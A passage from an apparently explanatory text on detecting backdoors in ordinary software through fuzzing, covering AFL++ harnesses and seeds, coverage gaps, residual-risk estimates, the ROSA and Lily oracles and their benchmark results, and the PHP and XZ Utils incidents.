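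With seed files, the fuzzer doesn't have to rediscover the input format. AFL++'s guide suggests collecting valid files from wherever possible, including test suites and old bug reports, then removing those that add no coverage and making the rest as short as possible. Shortening the parser's input from 1,000 bytes to 100 cuts the average search from 2 million tries to about 200,000. A varied collection is better than a large one, since a whole branch of the program may go untested if the seeds omit a file type.

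The harness determines which part of the program the fuzzer can reach. According to the manual for *libFuzzer*, a fuzzer that comes with the LLVM compiler project, a harness should run quickly, do the same thing each time it gets the same bytes, and accept any input, including empty and huge ones. If the program's behaviour depends on the clock or on random numbers, the fuzzer may wrongly count that variation as new coverage.

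The manual also says that narrower harnesses are usually better. They work well for ordinary bugs because they are fast and waste few inputs, but they can miss backdoors. A harness that calls only the password-checking function would miss a trigger in the code that reads the network packet beforehand. No harness written for the web port would have found the Tenda backdoor, whose trigger arrived on a separate port. An auditor therefore needs at least one harness for every place where outsiders can send data. Servers need extra work because AFL++ has no direct support for network services, so the auditor may have to alter the program to read from a file instead.

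### Reading a coverage report

In a sample coverage result from AFL++'s guide, 7,849 saved inputs reached 4,331 of the program's 9,960 edges, or 43.48%. An auditor can't tell much about backdoors from the percentage alone, because the hidden code might take up only two or three edges and could go unexecuted even at 99% coverage. The auditor also needs to check which lines ran, as the guide recommends.

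A line-by-line report lists how many times each line of source code ran. For the parser, it might show that the eight-byte comparison ran 40 million times and the line below it never ran. The auditor doesn't need the fuzzer to solve the comparison, because the trigger value is written in the source, and can go straight to reading the code that the comparison guards to find out what it does.

Most code that a fuzzer never runs has an innocent explanation, so auditors need to sort the coverage gaps by cause. SRLabs, a security research company, recommends classifying each gap as unreachable code, a missing seed or a missing harness. A search for backdoors needs a few more categories.

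| Why the code did not run | What the auditor can do |
|---|---|
| The feature was switched off | Run a separate campaign with it on |
| No seed comes close to it | Add an input that does |
| No harness calls it | Write one |
| It handles a failure, such as a lack of memory | Simulate the failure |
| A comparison before it was never satisfied | Try splitting or matching, then read the condition |
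| No apparent reason | Read the code and find out who added it, and why |

The last two rows deserve the most attention. Developers can normally explain what a piece of code is for and which input reaches it. If nobody can, and the code opens a shell or skips a password check, the auditor has found what Thomas and Francillon count as a sign of intent, without triggering the code.

A fully covered function can still misbehave on one value. GitHub's *Bugs that survive the heat of continuous fuzzing* describes a function in a small web server that had run 1,910 times without trouble, yet divided by a number that became zero when a field in the request was exactly 4,312. The code had no branch for that value, so the fuzzer had no new edge to find. Splitting and matching wouldn't have helped either, because the program never compared the field with anything. A planted bug of this type leaves no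 unexecuted line in the coverage report.

GitHub's remedy is to treat ranges of an important variable's values as separate branches, so the fuzzer keeps inputs that reach a new range. Doing this for every variable would overwhelm the fuzzer, so someone has to choose the important ones.

### Bugs that survived years of fuzzing

GitHub's article covers three projects enrolled in OSS-Fuzz, a free service that continuously fuzzes more than 1,300 open-source projects. The bugs it describes were presumably accidents rather than backdoors, but a planted trigger could also survive in any part of a program where an accidental bug can survive for years.

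In December 2024, a GitHub researcher found 29 new vulnerabilities in GStreamer, which plays audio and video on many Linux desktops and had been in OSS-Fuzz for seven years. It had two active fuzzing harnesses and about 19% code coverage. By comparison, the encryption library OpenSSL had 139 harnesses, and the compression library bzip2 had about 93% coverage. The researcher blames a false sense of security, since developers may enrol a project and then forget about it. Some enrolled projects fail to build, so OSS-Fuzz isn't testing them.

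Poppler, a library for displaying PDF files, looked better, with 16 harnesses and about 60% coverage. But the libraries it depended on had no instrumentation, so the fuzzer got no feedback from them. The document viewers that use Poppler also shipped with DjVuLibre, a library for an older document format, which was missing from the OSS-Fuzz build. The researcher found a critical vulnerability in DjVuLibre, and a colleague showed that it let an attacker take over a computer when the user opened a malicious file. Poppler's coverage report could not have revealed this gap because it listed only the code in the build.

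In the third project, Exiv2, outside researchers were still reporting vulnerabilities after more than three years of fuzzing. Exiv2 reads and writes the metadata in image files. Testers had concentrated on the code that reads it, the more obvious target, and neglected the code that writes it.

The researcher now tries to reach more than 90% coverage before moving on to other techniques. That is a reasonable goal for an auditor too, but the Poppler case suggests first listing every component that ships with the product and checking that the build includes it.

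### Where a near miss gives no help

The search can advance only if the fuzzer can distinguish a nearly correct input from a completely wrong one. It can't do this when a program hashes part of its input and compares the result with a stored value, because changing one byte of the input changes the whole hash. Matching compared values to bytes in the input also fails, because the hash doesn't appear there. Nor can the fuzzer produce a valid digital signature, which requires a secret key, as with the XZ Utils backdoor. Encrypting or compressing the entire input also hides the effect of small changes.

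Ordinary checksums are easier to handle. A file often carries its own checksum, which the program recomputes to detect damage. Auditors with source code can remove the check from the test build. REDQUEEN does the equivalent on binaries by making suspected checksum tests always succeed. It then continues the search and repairs the checksum in any promising input. If the repaired input doesn't reach the same code in the original program, the tool discards it.

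An auditor can also force a hash or signature check to succeed in a test build so that the fuzzer can reach the code behind it. This won't reveal the input an attacker would send, but it can show what the attacker would gain.

Strict input formats slow the search down. Certificates, for example, have nested fields whose lengths must agree, so the program rejects most random changes immediately. To get around this, Airbus Seclab wrote a custom mutator, a component that edits the format's fields and then converts the result into a valid certificate. Someone has to write a separate mutator for each format.

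Coverage-guided fuzzing also struggles with triggers that depend on the order of events. The edge map records which jumps happened but not their sequence, so two runs that pass through the same code in a different order can look identical. AFL++ can also record some of the steps before each jump, but this gives the fuzzer a much larger set of things to cover.

Fuzzers also limit the size of each input and the duration of each run, because the method depends on speed. According to GitHub, AFL's size limit is 1 megabyte and a typical time limit is 1 to 10 milliseconds. One bug in libxml2 needs an input of more than 2 gigabytes, and another, in Poppler, took 12 hours to trigger. GitHub's researcher knows of no effective fuzzing strategy for such cases and instead uses static analysis or reads the code by hand.

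### Deciding when to stop

AFL++ runs until someone stops it. According to a rule of thumb in its guide, a campaign that has found no new path for a day or a week is unlikely to find much more, although changing the settings or using a different fuzzer may help.

Marcel Böhme, a software testing researcher, proposed a more exact method in *STADS* (2018), using statistics from ecology. Just as an ecologist can use the species already recorded in a forest to estimate the chance that the next specimen belongs to a new one, a tester can use the edges already recorded to estimate the chance that the next run reaches a new edge. The aim is to estimate the residual risk, which is the probability that the next input reveals a bug when the campaign has found none.

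The simplest estimate uses a formula by I. J. Good and Alan Turing. Count the edges that the campaign has seen exactly once, and divide by the number of runs:

U ≈ V₁ / n

Here V₁ is the number of edges seen in only one run, n is the number of runs, and U is the expected number of new edges in the next run. This works because any one of the n runs, if it had come last, would have discovered exactly the edges that appear in no other run. Averaged over all n runs, the number of such edges is V₁ / n.

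Suppose a campaign has made 10⁹ runs and seen 50 edges exactly once each. The estimate is 50 / 10⁹, or 5 × 10⁻⁸, which suggests that the next run has at most about a 1 in 20 million chance of finding a new edge. At 10,000 runs a second, the tester could expect to wait at least about half an hour for one.

The figure is an upper estimate for two reasons. A single run can discover several edges at once, so the expected number of new edges is at least as large as the chance of finding any. Also, most new edges aren't bugs. Lee and Böhme show how large the first effect can be with an imaginary program in which a rare path runs through about a thousand blocks. When the fuzzer first takes this path, on the 100th run, the estimate jumps from 0.04 to 10.21, although a probability can't exceed 1.

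They propose counting the runs that contain at least one once-only edge, instead of counting the edges. In their example, this gives 3 runs out of 100, or 0.03. If the 50 edges in the billion-run campaign came from only 10 runs, the estimate would fall from 5 × 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁸. On eight real programs, the new method's median error was about one-fifth of the old method's.

These estimates assume that each run is an independent draw from the same source, as it is when a fuzzer generates inputs without feedback. AFL++ violates this assumption because every new seed changes the inputs that follow, and the chance of finding a particular bug rises as the search gets closer to it. Böhme and Liyanage (2021), in *Estimating Residual Risk in Greybox Fuzzing*, call this adaptive bias. They warn that an engineer who relies on the simple estimates may stop fuzzing when reaching the intended level of risk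 would take orders of magnitude longer.

Lee and Böhme measured the error in residual-risk estimates for 24-hour coverage-guided fuzzing campaigns. One existing estimator underestimated the chance of a discovery by a factor of at least 100 on every program. Their own method overestimated it, typically by a factor of 10 to 100. Overestimating is safer for an auditor because it leads to more testing. Still, with errors this large, a residual-risk estimate is better suited to comparing two stages of the same campaign than to making a promise in an audit report.

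Even a perfect estimate would describe only the inputs the tester generates, not the ones an attacker would choose, and the rule of three has the same limit. If the auditor of the eight-byte parser forgot to turn on splitting or matching, the fuzzer's chance of hitting the trigger on any one run would be far too small to affect an estimate of 5 × 10⁻⁸.

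## Recognising a backdoor when the search sets it off

Suppose the fuzzer has assembled all eight bytes of the parser's trigger. The hidden code runs, a new edge appears in the coverage map, and AFL++ saves the input as another seed. It raises no alarm because it flags crashes, and the program hasn't crashed. Testers often add sanitizers, extra checks that stop a program when it misuses memory, but a backdoor can work without misusing memory.

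The auditor could then have the trigger on disk without knowing it. In experiments by Kokkonis and colleagues, an eight-hour campaign on the backdoored ProFTPD saved 2,995 seeds on average, and one on PHP's web server saved more than 11,000. At two minutes per seed, checking the ProFTPD seeds by hand would take about 100 hours.

### Checking a relation between two runs

In software testing, the oracle problem is the difficulty of judging whether a program behaved correctly on a given run. Testers can check a fixed list of cases against known answers, but nobody has worked out the right answers for the millions of inputs a fuzzer generates.

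A metamorphic oracle checks a relation that should hold between two runs of the same program, so the tester does not need to know the correct output of either run. For example, a search for flights under €200 should never return a flight that is missing from the results for flights under €300. Mouha and colleagues tested hash functions this way, checking that changing a bit of the message changed the hash. Other researchers have used metamorphic oracles with fuzzers to find logic errors in compilers and database systems.

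A differential oracle gives the same input to two programs that should agree and reports any disagreement. Voyiatzis and colleagues used one to compare their Trojan-infected circuits with a trusted AES implementation. Auditors of router firmware seldom have a trusted second copy to compare with, so a metamorphic oracle, which checks whether a program's outputs for related inputs satisfy an expected relation, is often more practical. It is hard to find a relation that holds for ordinary inputs but fails when an input triggers the backdoor.

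### How ROSA chooses what to compare

Kokkonis and colleagues based their tool, ROSA, on the relation that similar inputs should have similar effects on the computer. They illustrate it with sudo, a Unix tool that lets a permitted user run a command as someone else, usually root, after checking a password. Their altered copy also accepts one fixed password from anybody. A wrong password normally produces an error message, but the planted one makes sudo run the command in a new process, which takes different system calls. A fuzzer that was never given a valid password should therefore trigger only the error, and any other behaviour is suspicious.

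If the password is sudo's only input, there are two groups of inputs, right passwords and wrong ones. Kokkonis and colleagues call such groups input families. The program's specification treats the inputs in a family alike, so they take similar paths through the code and have similar effects. Once user names, commands and options can vary too, sudo has far too many families to list, so ROSA uses coverage to guess which inputs belong together.

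ROSA works in two phases. In the first, which lasts about a minute, the fuzzer collects *representative inputs*, each covering a different combination of edges, and ROSA records which types of system call the program makes on each one. The assumption is that a backdoor responds to so few inputs that a short search is unlikely to set it off. In the second phase, the fuzzer runs for hours. For each new input, ROSA finds the representative input with the closest coverage, compares the types of system call the program makes on the two, and reports any difference.

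ROSA describes an input x by two lists of ones and zeros. The list e(x) marks the edges that x covered, and s(x) marks the types of system call it used. The Hamming distance H between two lists is the number of positions in which they differ. The closest representative to x is the r with the smallest H(e(x), e(r)), and ROSA reports x if H(s(x), s(r)) is greater than 0.

The paper works through a small example, a program with four edges and three possible types of system call. The call *read* reads data, *kill* sends a signal to a process, and *open* opens a file.

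| Input | Edges 1–4 | read, kill, open | Edge distance from new input | Call distance from new input |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New input | 1 1 1 1 | 1 0 1 | – | – |
| Representative A | 1 0 1 0 | 0 0 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Representative B | 0 1 0 0 | 0 0 0 | 3 | 2 |

A is closer to the new input than B is, because A differs from it on two edges and B differs on three. The new input used *read* and A did not, so the call distance is 1 and ROSA reports the new input. If A and B had been equally close, ROSA would have reported the new input only if its calls differed from those of both.

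A single extra *read* does not prove there is a backdoor, and with a rule this strict, the result depends heavily on which inputs the first phase collected. Suppose it had also found an input C that covered edges 1, 2 and 3 and used *read* and *open*. C would be the closest representative, with an edge distance of 1, and its calls would match exactly, so ROSA would treat the new input as safe. This would spare the auditor a false alarm if C was harmless, but it would hide the backdoor from the second phase if C had set it off.

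These rules come from the original 2025 paper. On the project's GitHub page, Kokkonis and colleagues announce a second version with minor corrections to how ROSA selects representative inputs. A summary on their website also words the comparison slightly differently. In that wording, ROSA looks for a representative with similar edges *and* the same system calls, and reports the input if there is none. The corrected version is the better starting point for anyone reimplementing the method.

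### Setting the length of the first phase

If the first phase is too short, the fuzzer misses whole families of legitimate inputs. When inputs from those families appear in the second phase, ROSA has nothing suitable to compare them with and reports them as suspicious. If the first phase is too long, the fuzzer may trigger the backdoor and save that input as an example of normal behaviour, which Kokkonis and colleagues call backdoor contamination.

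The researchers tried first phases lasting from 30 seconds to 20 minutes. As expected, longer first phases left fewer inputs to inspect but caused more runs to miss the backdoor. Even at the worst settings, an expert had only about 7 inputs to inspect, and 72% of runs succeeded. They settled on one minute because they cared more about detection than saving labour.

At that setting, contamination occurred in 10 of 180 runs (5.56%) and never prevented detection. One reason is that a backdoor can usually be reached from many families. For example, the sudo password works with many combinations of options, and a minute of fuzzing is unlikely to hit the backdoor through all of them.

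But the researchers chose one minute using the same backdoors they reported results on, so the setting may work less well on other programs. In a later paper, *Not In My Git Yard*, Kokkonis, Marcozzi and Zacchiroli (2026) write that the length needs careful calibration for each program, fuzzer configuration and computing environment. An auditor facing an unfamiliar program has no known backdoor to calibrate against, so a reasonable precaution is to repeat the campaign with several lengths and vet the reports from all of them.

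### Building a collection of backdoors

Kokkonis and colleagues needed working backdoors to test ROSA, but few were available. They followed up 15 reports of backdoors and couldn't obtain samples for four. Of the other 11, five ran on ordinary Linux PCs, the only machines that ROSA supports. The researchers tried to port the remaining six but failed with two, which depended on libraries and hardware they couldn't replace. They also dropped XZ Utils and the router case that turned out to be a false alarm.

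That left seven authentic backdoors. Four come from routers made by Belkin, D-Link, Linksys and Tenda, and the other three from attacks on PHP, ProFTPD and vsFTPd. The sudo example and nine others are synthetic. A researcher who had no part in developing ROSA planted those nine in widely used open-source programs, and ROSA's developers searched for them without knowing how they worked. The full set of 17 is called ROSARUM.

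The benchmark omits XZ because no fuzzer could pass its signature check in a reasonable time. Leaving it out was sensible in a test of the oracle, which can only evaluate behaviour that occurs. But it means ROSA's success rate applies only to triggers that fuzzing has some chance of reaching.

Each program also comes in a version that prints a marker whenever an input reaches the backdoor. The marker let the researchers tell whether a run failed because the fuzzer never produced the trigger or because the oracle didn't recognise it.

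### What happened in 180 runs

Kokkonis and colleagues ran ROSA ten times on each backdoor, for eight hours each time. They tested Belkin twice, with different seeds, for a total of 180 runs. ROSA found the backdoor in 156 of them, or 87%, and took about an hour and a half on average. The oracle recognised the backdoor every time the fuzzer triggered it. In the 24 failed runs, the fuzzer never reached the trigger.

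They also tested Stringer, an older tool that searches a binary for fixed strings likely to be part of a trigger. It was the only one of four earlier backdoor detectors that they could still obtain and run. The table covers every program on which ROSA failed at least once and four of the 11 on which it never failed.

| Program | ROSA runs that succeeded | Average time | Inputs to vet (average) | Stringer (strings to inspect) |
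|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linksys router | 10 of 10 | 1 min | 1 | Missed (0) |
| vsFTPd | 10 of 10 | 6 min | 4 | Missed (117) |
| D-Link router | 10 of 10 | 15 min | 9 | Missed (113) |
| SQLite3, a database | 10 of 10 | 1 h 3 min | 26 | Missed (226) |
| PHP web server | 9 of 10 | 2 h 4 min | 8 | Found (573) |
| Lua, a language interpreter | 9 of 10 | 4 h 8 min | 12 | Missed (36) |
| libpng, an image library | 8 of 10 | 2 h 25 min | 2 | Found (9) |
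| libsndfile, a sound library | 7 of 10 | 5 h 5 min | 12 | Found (8) |
| ProFTPD | 6 of 10 | 3 h 38 min | 8 | Found (314) |
| Belkin router, standard seeds | 0 of 10 | – | 4 | Missed (0) |
| Belkin router, URL seeds | 7 of 10 | 3 h 49 min | 5 | Missed (0) |

The Belkin results show that success can depend heavily on the seeds. With AFL++'s standard seeds for web servers, the fuzzer never set off the backdoor in 80 hours. The researchers then used very short requests containing little except a web address, so that mutations would concentrate on the code that parses addresses, and seven of ten runs succeeded. The claim that ROSA finds all 17 backdoors includes these runs; with standard seeds alone, the figure is 16. The new seeds were a reasonable choice, because a web address is a convenient place for a trigger, but the researchers chose them after the standard ones had failed. An auditor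 whose campaign produces no reports would not know to try different seeds.

Repeating a campaign also helps, because fuzzing is random. ROSA found the ProFTPD backdoor in 6 of 10 runs. If that is its true success rate, three independent runs would all miss it only about 6% of the time.

Stringer found 4 of the 17 backdoors. It was nearly 2,000 times faster than ROSA on average, but it left an expert with about 308 strings to inspect, compared with 7 inputs for ROSA. Each string also takes more work to check, since the expert has to find it in the binary and figure out what the surrounding code does.

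Stringer is more useful than these averages suggest. All four backdoors it found are among the six that ROSA sometimes missed. It found the libsndfile trigger in 5 seconds, in a list of eight strings, while ROSA took five hours on average and failed in three runs. Stringer takes seconds or minutes, so an auditor could run it first and start ROSA while reading the results.

The oracle's perfect record also calls for some caution, because the 156 runs covered only 17 different backdoors, and repeated runs on the same backdoor provide little evidence about others. By the reasoning behind the rule of three, 17 successes without a failure are compatible with a miss rate of up to about 16%. That limit assumes the 17 are a random sample of all backdoors, but ten were made for the test and the rest were ones that somebody had already found and could still run.

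### From a report to a verdict

A ROSA report lists an input, the representative it was compared with, and the system calls that differ. It doesn't show whether the difference is legitimate. Kokkonis and colleagues know of no fully automatic way to decide this, because someone has to understand what the program is supposed to do.

The expert runs the program on both inputs under a tracing tool such as strace, which lists each system call with its arguments. After hiding every call except those in the report, the expert compares the two lists. For the ProFTPD backdoor, the calls that remained were:

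1. *clone3*, which creates a new process.
2. *setuid(0)*, which gives the process the identity of user number 0, or root.
3. *setgid(0)*, which does the same for the user group.
4. *execve("/bin/sh", ...)*, which replaces the process with a shell.

A file server should not open a root shell for someone who hasn't logged in. The input was 14 lines long, and one line contained the HELP command followed by the attackers' made-up word. The expert had both the payload and a likely trigger without disassembling the binary. To meet Thomas and Francillon's standard for detection, an analyst would still have to trace the path from the trigger to the payload in the code.

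The sudo case takes more thought to recognise. In slides from a 2025 conference talk, Kokkonis and colleagues show that the calls left after filtering create a process and run *id*, a harmless command that prints the current user's identity. Sudo does the same after a user enters a correct password. The calls are suspicious only because the fuzzer never had a correct password, and the expert has to know that.

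If the first phase in the same example had included a valid login, that login might have been the closest match in coverage to the planted password, and both would have produced the same system calls. ROSA could then have judged the planted password safe. The researchers avoid this by assuming that the real password is strong and that the fuzzer never receives it. An auditor looking for ways around a login should therefore keep valid credentials out of the seeds for at least one campaign, even though they would help the fuzzer reach more code.

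Vetting took about two minutes per input, or about 14 minutes for the average of 7 inputs. SQLite3, the worst case, averaged 26 inputs, which took nearly an hour. Without the oracle, vetting its 4,705 saved seeds would have taken more than 150 hours. ROSA also discards a report if an earlier one involved the same representative and the same difference in calls, which cuts reports roughly tenfold.

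The figure of 7 is an estimate, for successful runs, of how many reports an expert must draw at random to have a 95% chance of picking one that sets off the backdoor, not the total number of reports. If a run produced 20 reports and 5 of them contained the trigger, the expert would need to draw 9. An expert can stop after finding a backdoor, but has to go through every report to clear a program.

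All 17 programs contained a backdoor, so the experiments don't directly measure the work involved in auditing clean software. The ten Belkin runs with standard seeds come closest, because the hidden code never ran. ROSA still reported between 2 and 6 inputs in each run, all false alarms. That is tolerable in a one-off audit of a product but would be a nuisance in a check that developers run many times a day.

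### Payloads that leave the system calls unchanged

ROSA can recognise a backdoor only if the payload changes the types of system call the program makes. *Not In My Git Yard* argues that the payload must do this, because a program can affect the outside world only through the operating system. On this argument, any backdoor that does something meaningful has to make system calls, so monitoring can detect it.

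A backdoor may well have to make system calls, but ordinary runs make them too, and ROSA records only which types occurred, not their number, order or arguments. If the parser's hidden code opened a shell, new types would appear in the record. If it changed one figure in the result, the parser would still open the file, read it and write an answer, as it does for any other file. The Volkswagen software is a real example of harm done through altered values, since it changed how the engine ran without giving anyone access.

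However, Kokkonis and colleagues report that ROSA detected several backdoors in the benchmark that use only system calls just as common in harmless runs. ROSA can do this because it compares an input with its closest representative rather than with everything the program does, and a call that is routine in one part of a server can be out of place in another.

That helps with payloads that open files or start programs in the wrong circumstances, but not with payloads that change only the content of an output. ROSARUM contains no payloads of that second kind, so it can't be used to measure how often ROSA would miss them. Its payloads run commands or code, get past a login, read or change memory, or read, encrypt or delete files.

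The researchers concede that an advanced backdoor might escape their oracle, but argue that ROSA still makes attackers' work harder, because they would have to build something more intricate and therefore more noticeable. This is plausible for an attacker who wants control of the machine, because taking control usually means starting a program or touching files that the server doesn't normally use. It is less convincing for an attacker who only wants a wrong result, since changing a number can take very little code. In a January 2026 talk at FOSDEM, a conference for free-software developers, two of the researchers also accepted that ROSA may miss programs that detect monitoring and change their behaviour, although none of the real backdoors they had examined did so.

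An auditor who relies on ROSA can therefore report that whenever an input changed the types of system call the program made, there was an innocent explanation. The auditor cannot rule out that one of the inputs set off a backdoor.

### Comparing outputs with a second program

An auditor can use a differential oracle to detect payloads that alter an output. This means running every file the fuzzer saves through both the suspect parser and an independent one, then comparing the results. If the trigger makes the suspect parser change a figure, the results will differ, regardless of which system calls the parser makes. The fuzzer still has to find the trigger, and someone has to decide which parser is wrong.

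The second program must also be free of the same fault. All the submitted implementations of the hash function BLAKE shared one bug, so comparing them with each other would not have exposed it. A deliberate backdoor is less likely to appear in two programs written by unconnected people, but it can if both use the same compromised library. Independent programs also disagree for reasons unrelated to a backdoor. One parser may accept a slightly damaged file that another rejects, and a fuzzer produces many damaged files.

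Comparing a program with an earlier version of itself usually produces fewer innocent differences. Suppose a web server makes unusual system calls when it refuses a very large upload. ROSA might report the input, but if last year's version makes the same calls, the recent changes didn't cause them. However, a backdoor already in the old version produces no difference, so this comparison misses it.

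Lily, the tool described in *Not In My Git Yard*, reports an input only if it triggers a set of system calls that is unusual for the new version and that the old version doesn't produce. In tests on harmless software updates, checking only the first condition caused false alarms in 20% of runs, checking only the second caused them in 58%, and checking both caused them in 4.3%.

Lily compares only system calls, so it too can miss a payload that only changes an output. Kokkonis and colleagues point to earlier research on regression testing, which checks whether a change has broken something that used to work. Tools from that research look for inputs on which two versions of a program return different values or outputs. An auditor who has both versions could use these tools to check for payloads that system calls don't reveal.

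## Checking each change and each release

An audit with a tool like ROSA examines one version of a program, but software keeps changing. The developers of PHP, a programming language used by many websites, have recorded more than 70,000 changes since 2011. Each change, and each package built from the result, is another chance to add a backdoor. An auditor checking a change can compare the new version with the previous one, but usually has minutes rather than hours.

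Developers normally keep source code in a repository, which records each change as a commit. From time to time, the project packages the code as a release for users. Many projects use continuous integration (CI), in which a server compiles the program and runs its tests after each commit. If a test fails, the server normally blocks the change until someone fixes it. Some projects also fuzz each commit, usually for about 10 minutes because developers need a quick answer. These runs look for crashes, so they can miss a hidden password.

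Kokkonis and colleagues describe three routes by which a backdoor enters open-source software. An attacker can get a malicious commit into the repository by persuading the maintainers to accept it or by taking over an account. An attacker can also tamper with only the release package, as happened to vsFTPd and ProFTPD, so testing the commits will not reveal the backdoor. Or the backdoor can be in a dependency, a separate library that the program uses, and the program's own code may not have changed.

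### Two commits under false names

On 28 March 2021, someone pushed two malicious commits to PHP's repository under the names of Rasmus Lerdorf, who created PHP, and Nikita Popov, one of its maintainers. Popov (2021) announced this on the project's mailing list. The code ran commands for anyone who sent a web request with a secret value in one field.

Developers noticed the first commit almost at once, and Popov reverted it (undid it with another commit). The attacker then restored the code under Popov's name, and the developers removed it again before it reached a release. Since Popov made the revert, the attacker more likely just tried again than planned the revert. Kokkonis and colleagues, however, interpret the revert as part of the attacker's plan to make the backdoor look fixed.

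Popov first suspected a break-in on the project's server. The access logs later showed that the attacker had logged in with a password, possibly one from a leaked user database. The project moved its main repository to GitHub, where it required a second proof of identity at login, and its developers discussed requiring a cryptographic signature on each commit. Anyone making a commit can enter any name as its author, so an unsigned change log is weak evidence of who wrote a suspect line.

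### A release that differed from its repository

XZ Utils is a set of compression tools with a library called liblzma. *Human-Certified Module Repositories for the AI Age* (Enyedi, 2026) reports that nearly 30,000 Debian and Ubuntu packages depend on it, directly or through other packages. In 2024, two releases of XZ contained a backdoor aimed at OpenSSH, a program for logging in to remote machines.

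OpenSSH doesn't use liblzma itself, but Debian and several other Linux distributions modify OpenSSH to work with systemd, which starts and supervises services. The modified version loads a systemd library that uses liblzma, so someone could have read every line of OpenSSH without finding the backdoor in liblzma.

Andres Freund, a developer who is not a security researcher, found the XZ backdoor after noticing that logins on Debian machines used too much processor time and that Valgrind, a tool that checks how programs use memory, reported errors. A login attempt that normally failed after 0.3 seconds now took 0.8. Freund (2024), in *backdoor in upstream xz/liblzma leading to ssh server compromise*, explained that the fault was in XZ's own files, though it had first looked like a problem with Debian's package. By then, the affected versions of XZ had mostly reached only pre-release versions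 of Linux distributions.

Most of the hidden code in XZ was in the public repository, inside supposed test files, but the line of the build instructions that triggered its installation was only in the release packages. Comparing a package with the repository would have exposed the extra line, although release packages often contain generated files that the repository legitimately lacks. The installation also ran only in certain builds, so an auditor who compiled XZ differently could have tested a library without the hidden code.

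Fuzzing the right build wouldn't have set off the payload either, because the trigger needed the attacker's private key. Kokkonis and colleagues note that the attackers had also disabled the project's CI fuzzing. The delay Freund noticed came from setup code that ran whenever OpenSSH started, before any trigger arrived. Routinely comparing start-up times between versions might therefore have caught the backdoor.

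The XZ attack used more than one of the three routes. It involved malicious commits and an altered release package, and it reached OpenSSH through a dependency. Freund thought the committer was probably directly involved, because they had also discussed "fixes" for the resulting errors on several mailing lists. A review process that trusts its maintainers gives little protection against a malicious maintainer.

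### How Lily compares two versions

Kokkonis and colleagues presented Lily in October 2026 as a way to check for backdoors within the time limits of CI. A project can run it on every commit, and a Linux distribution can run it on every new release, comparing the package and its dependencies with the versions it shipped before. Checking releases covers tampered packages and compromised dependencies, which checks on a project's own commits can miss.

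Lily starts from a set of seeds that AFL++ saved while fuzzing the previous version. When a new version arrives, the check works as follows:

1. Lily runs the new version on the saved seeds and records a profile for each, meaning the set of system call types that the program used. These profiles define normal behaviour.
2. AFL++ fuzzes the new version for 10 minutes. Lily records the profile of each input it saves and treats the input as safe if the profile exactly matches a normal one.
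3. If there is no match, Lily runs the old version on the same input. If the old version produces the same profile, the change didn't cause the behaviour and Lily ignores it.
4. Lily reports any input that remains.

Let N(x) be the new version's profile on input x, O(x) the old version's profile, and R the set of saved seeds. Lily reports x if

N(x) ≠ N(r) for every r in R, and N(x) ≠ O(x).

The normal profiles come from the new version so that ordinary improvements don't raise alarms. Suppose the developers add a log file that the program opens on every run. A simple comparison with the old version would report every input, because every profile has changed. But the new version also opens the log when Lily runs it on the saved seeds, so Lily counts the behaviour as normal.

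This design avoids having to calibrate ROSA's short first phase. But Lily can't find a backdoor that was already in the old version, so Kokkonis and colleagues suggest a one-time ROSA audit before switching Lily on. Lily's comparison is also coarser, because ROSA compares an input with the inputs most similar to it, whereas Lily accepts a profile that matches any saved seed, even one that exercises a different part of the program.

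Lily traces the behaviour to lines of code by recording which changed lines ran on the suspicious input and using a debugger to find the lines that led to the unusual system calls. Its report shows the input and the lines that appear in both sets, or all the lines from both if the sets don't overlap.

The altered vsFTPd release differed from the previous official one by 1,407 lines in five files. Lily's report narrowed these to seven lines in one file, which wait for a network connection and attach a shell to it. A reviewer can see the problem in a minute or two, and the report also includes the username that triggers the backdoor. PHP releases differed by an average of 2.1 million lines, which Lily reduced to 11. Reports averaged 12 lines or fewer for every program, and every report pointed to code that revealed the backdoor.

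### What ten minutes of fuzzing finds

Kokkonis and colleagues tested Lily on 13 open-source programs from ROSARUM, leaving out the four routers because their source code and history weren't available. They used 13 backdoored and 432 harmless commits, and 50 backdoored and 50 harmless releases. The releases came from recent versions of Debian and Ubuntu. They tested each change in 20 separate ten-minute runs.

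They also ran an ablation study, which tested each of Lily's two conditions on its own.

| Runs that raised an alarm | Commits | Releases |
|---|---|---|
| Backdoored, full Lily | 233 of 260 (90%) | 828 of 1,000 (83%) |
| Harmless, full Lily | 17 of 8,640 (0.2%) | 43 of 1,000 (4.3%) |
| Harmless, "unusual" condition only | 1,168 of 8,640 (14%) | 199 of 1,000 (20%) |
| Harmless, "new" condition only | 902 of 8,640 (10%) | 581 of 1,000 (58%) |

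The "new" condition does worst on releases, where months or years of legitimate changes arrive together. The ablation covered only harmless changes, so it doesn't show how many backdoors Lily misses by requiring both conditions.

Lily detected every backdoor in at least one of 20 runs. This is encouraging, but a project that fuzzes each commit only once would have just one chance to catch a backdoor. Lily detected the vsFTPd backdoor in all 20 runs, the PHP commit in 16 and the ProFTPD backdoor in 14. Kokkonis and colleagues conclude that it would probably have prevented all three attacks, which is fair, though prevention was not certain. Someone would also have had to run Lily on the altered server packages, and anyone that careful could have caught the vsFTPd copy by checking its signature.

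Lily's weakest results were on releases of ProFTPD, libpng and libsndfile, where its detection rate was 39% to 43%. These old releases came with early, limited harnesses. On commits, which had better harnesses, Lily found the same three backdoors in 65% to 80% of runs.

Harness quality matters even more outside the benchmark. Across 337 commits that changed code, the fuzzer reached on average only about 32% of the changed lines it could in principle have run. Coverage ranged from complete to very low, mostly because developers hadn't written harnesses for some of the changed code. The projects' latest harnesses typically covered such commits almost completely.

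The 90% detection rate therefore applies to backdoors in code that a harness can reach. If backdoors were spread evenly over the changed lines, and Lily found 90% of the ones in the roughly one-third of lines that the fuzzer reaches, it would find about 29% overall. This estimate is rough, and attackers don't choose locations at random. Still, a project should check the coverage of each change before relying on a run that reports no backdoors.

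The false alarms were also concentrated in a few updates. Four PHP commits, all large merges of many separate changes, caused 12 of the 17 alarms on commits. Two libsndfile updates caused 40 of the 43 alarms on releases by raising one in every run, so repeating the run would not have cleared them. The rate on releases was about 0.3% for the other 12 programs, so the average of 4.3% is a poor guide to any particular program.

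These results depend on a clean baseline. When Kokkonis and colleagues tested Lily with a poisoned baseline, detection fell to 54% on commits and 46% on releases. A hardened mode restored it to 90% and 84%, but raised false alarms to about 2.5% and 18%. The researchers recommend using this mode on a random sample of changes, so that attackers can't count on avoiding it and maintainers get a manageable number of extra alarms.

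### Most alarms will be false

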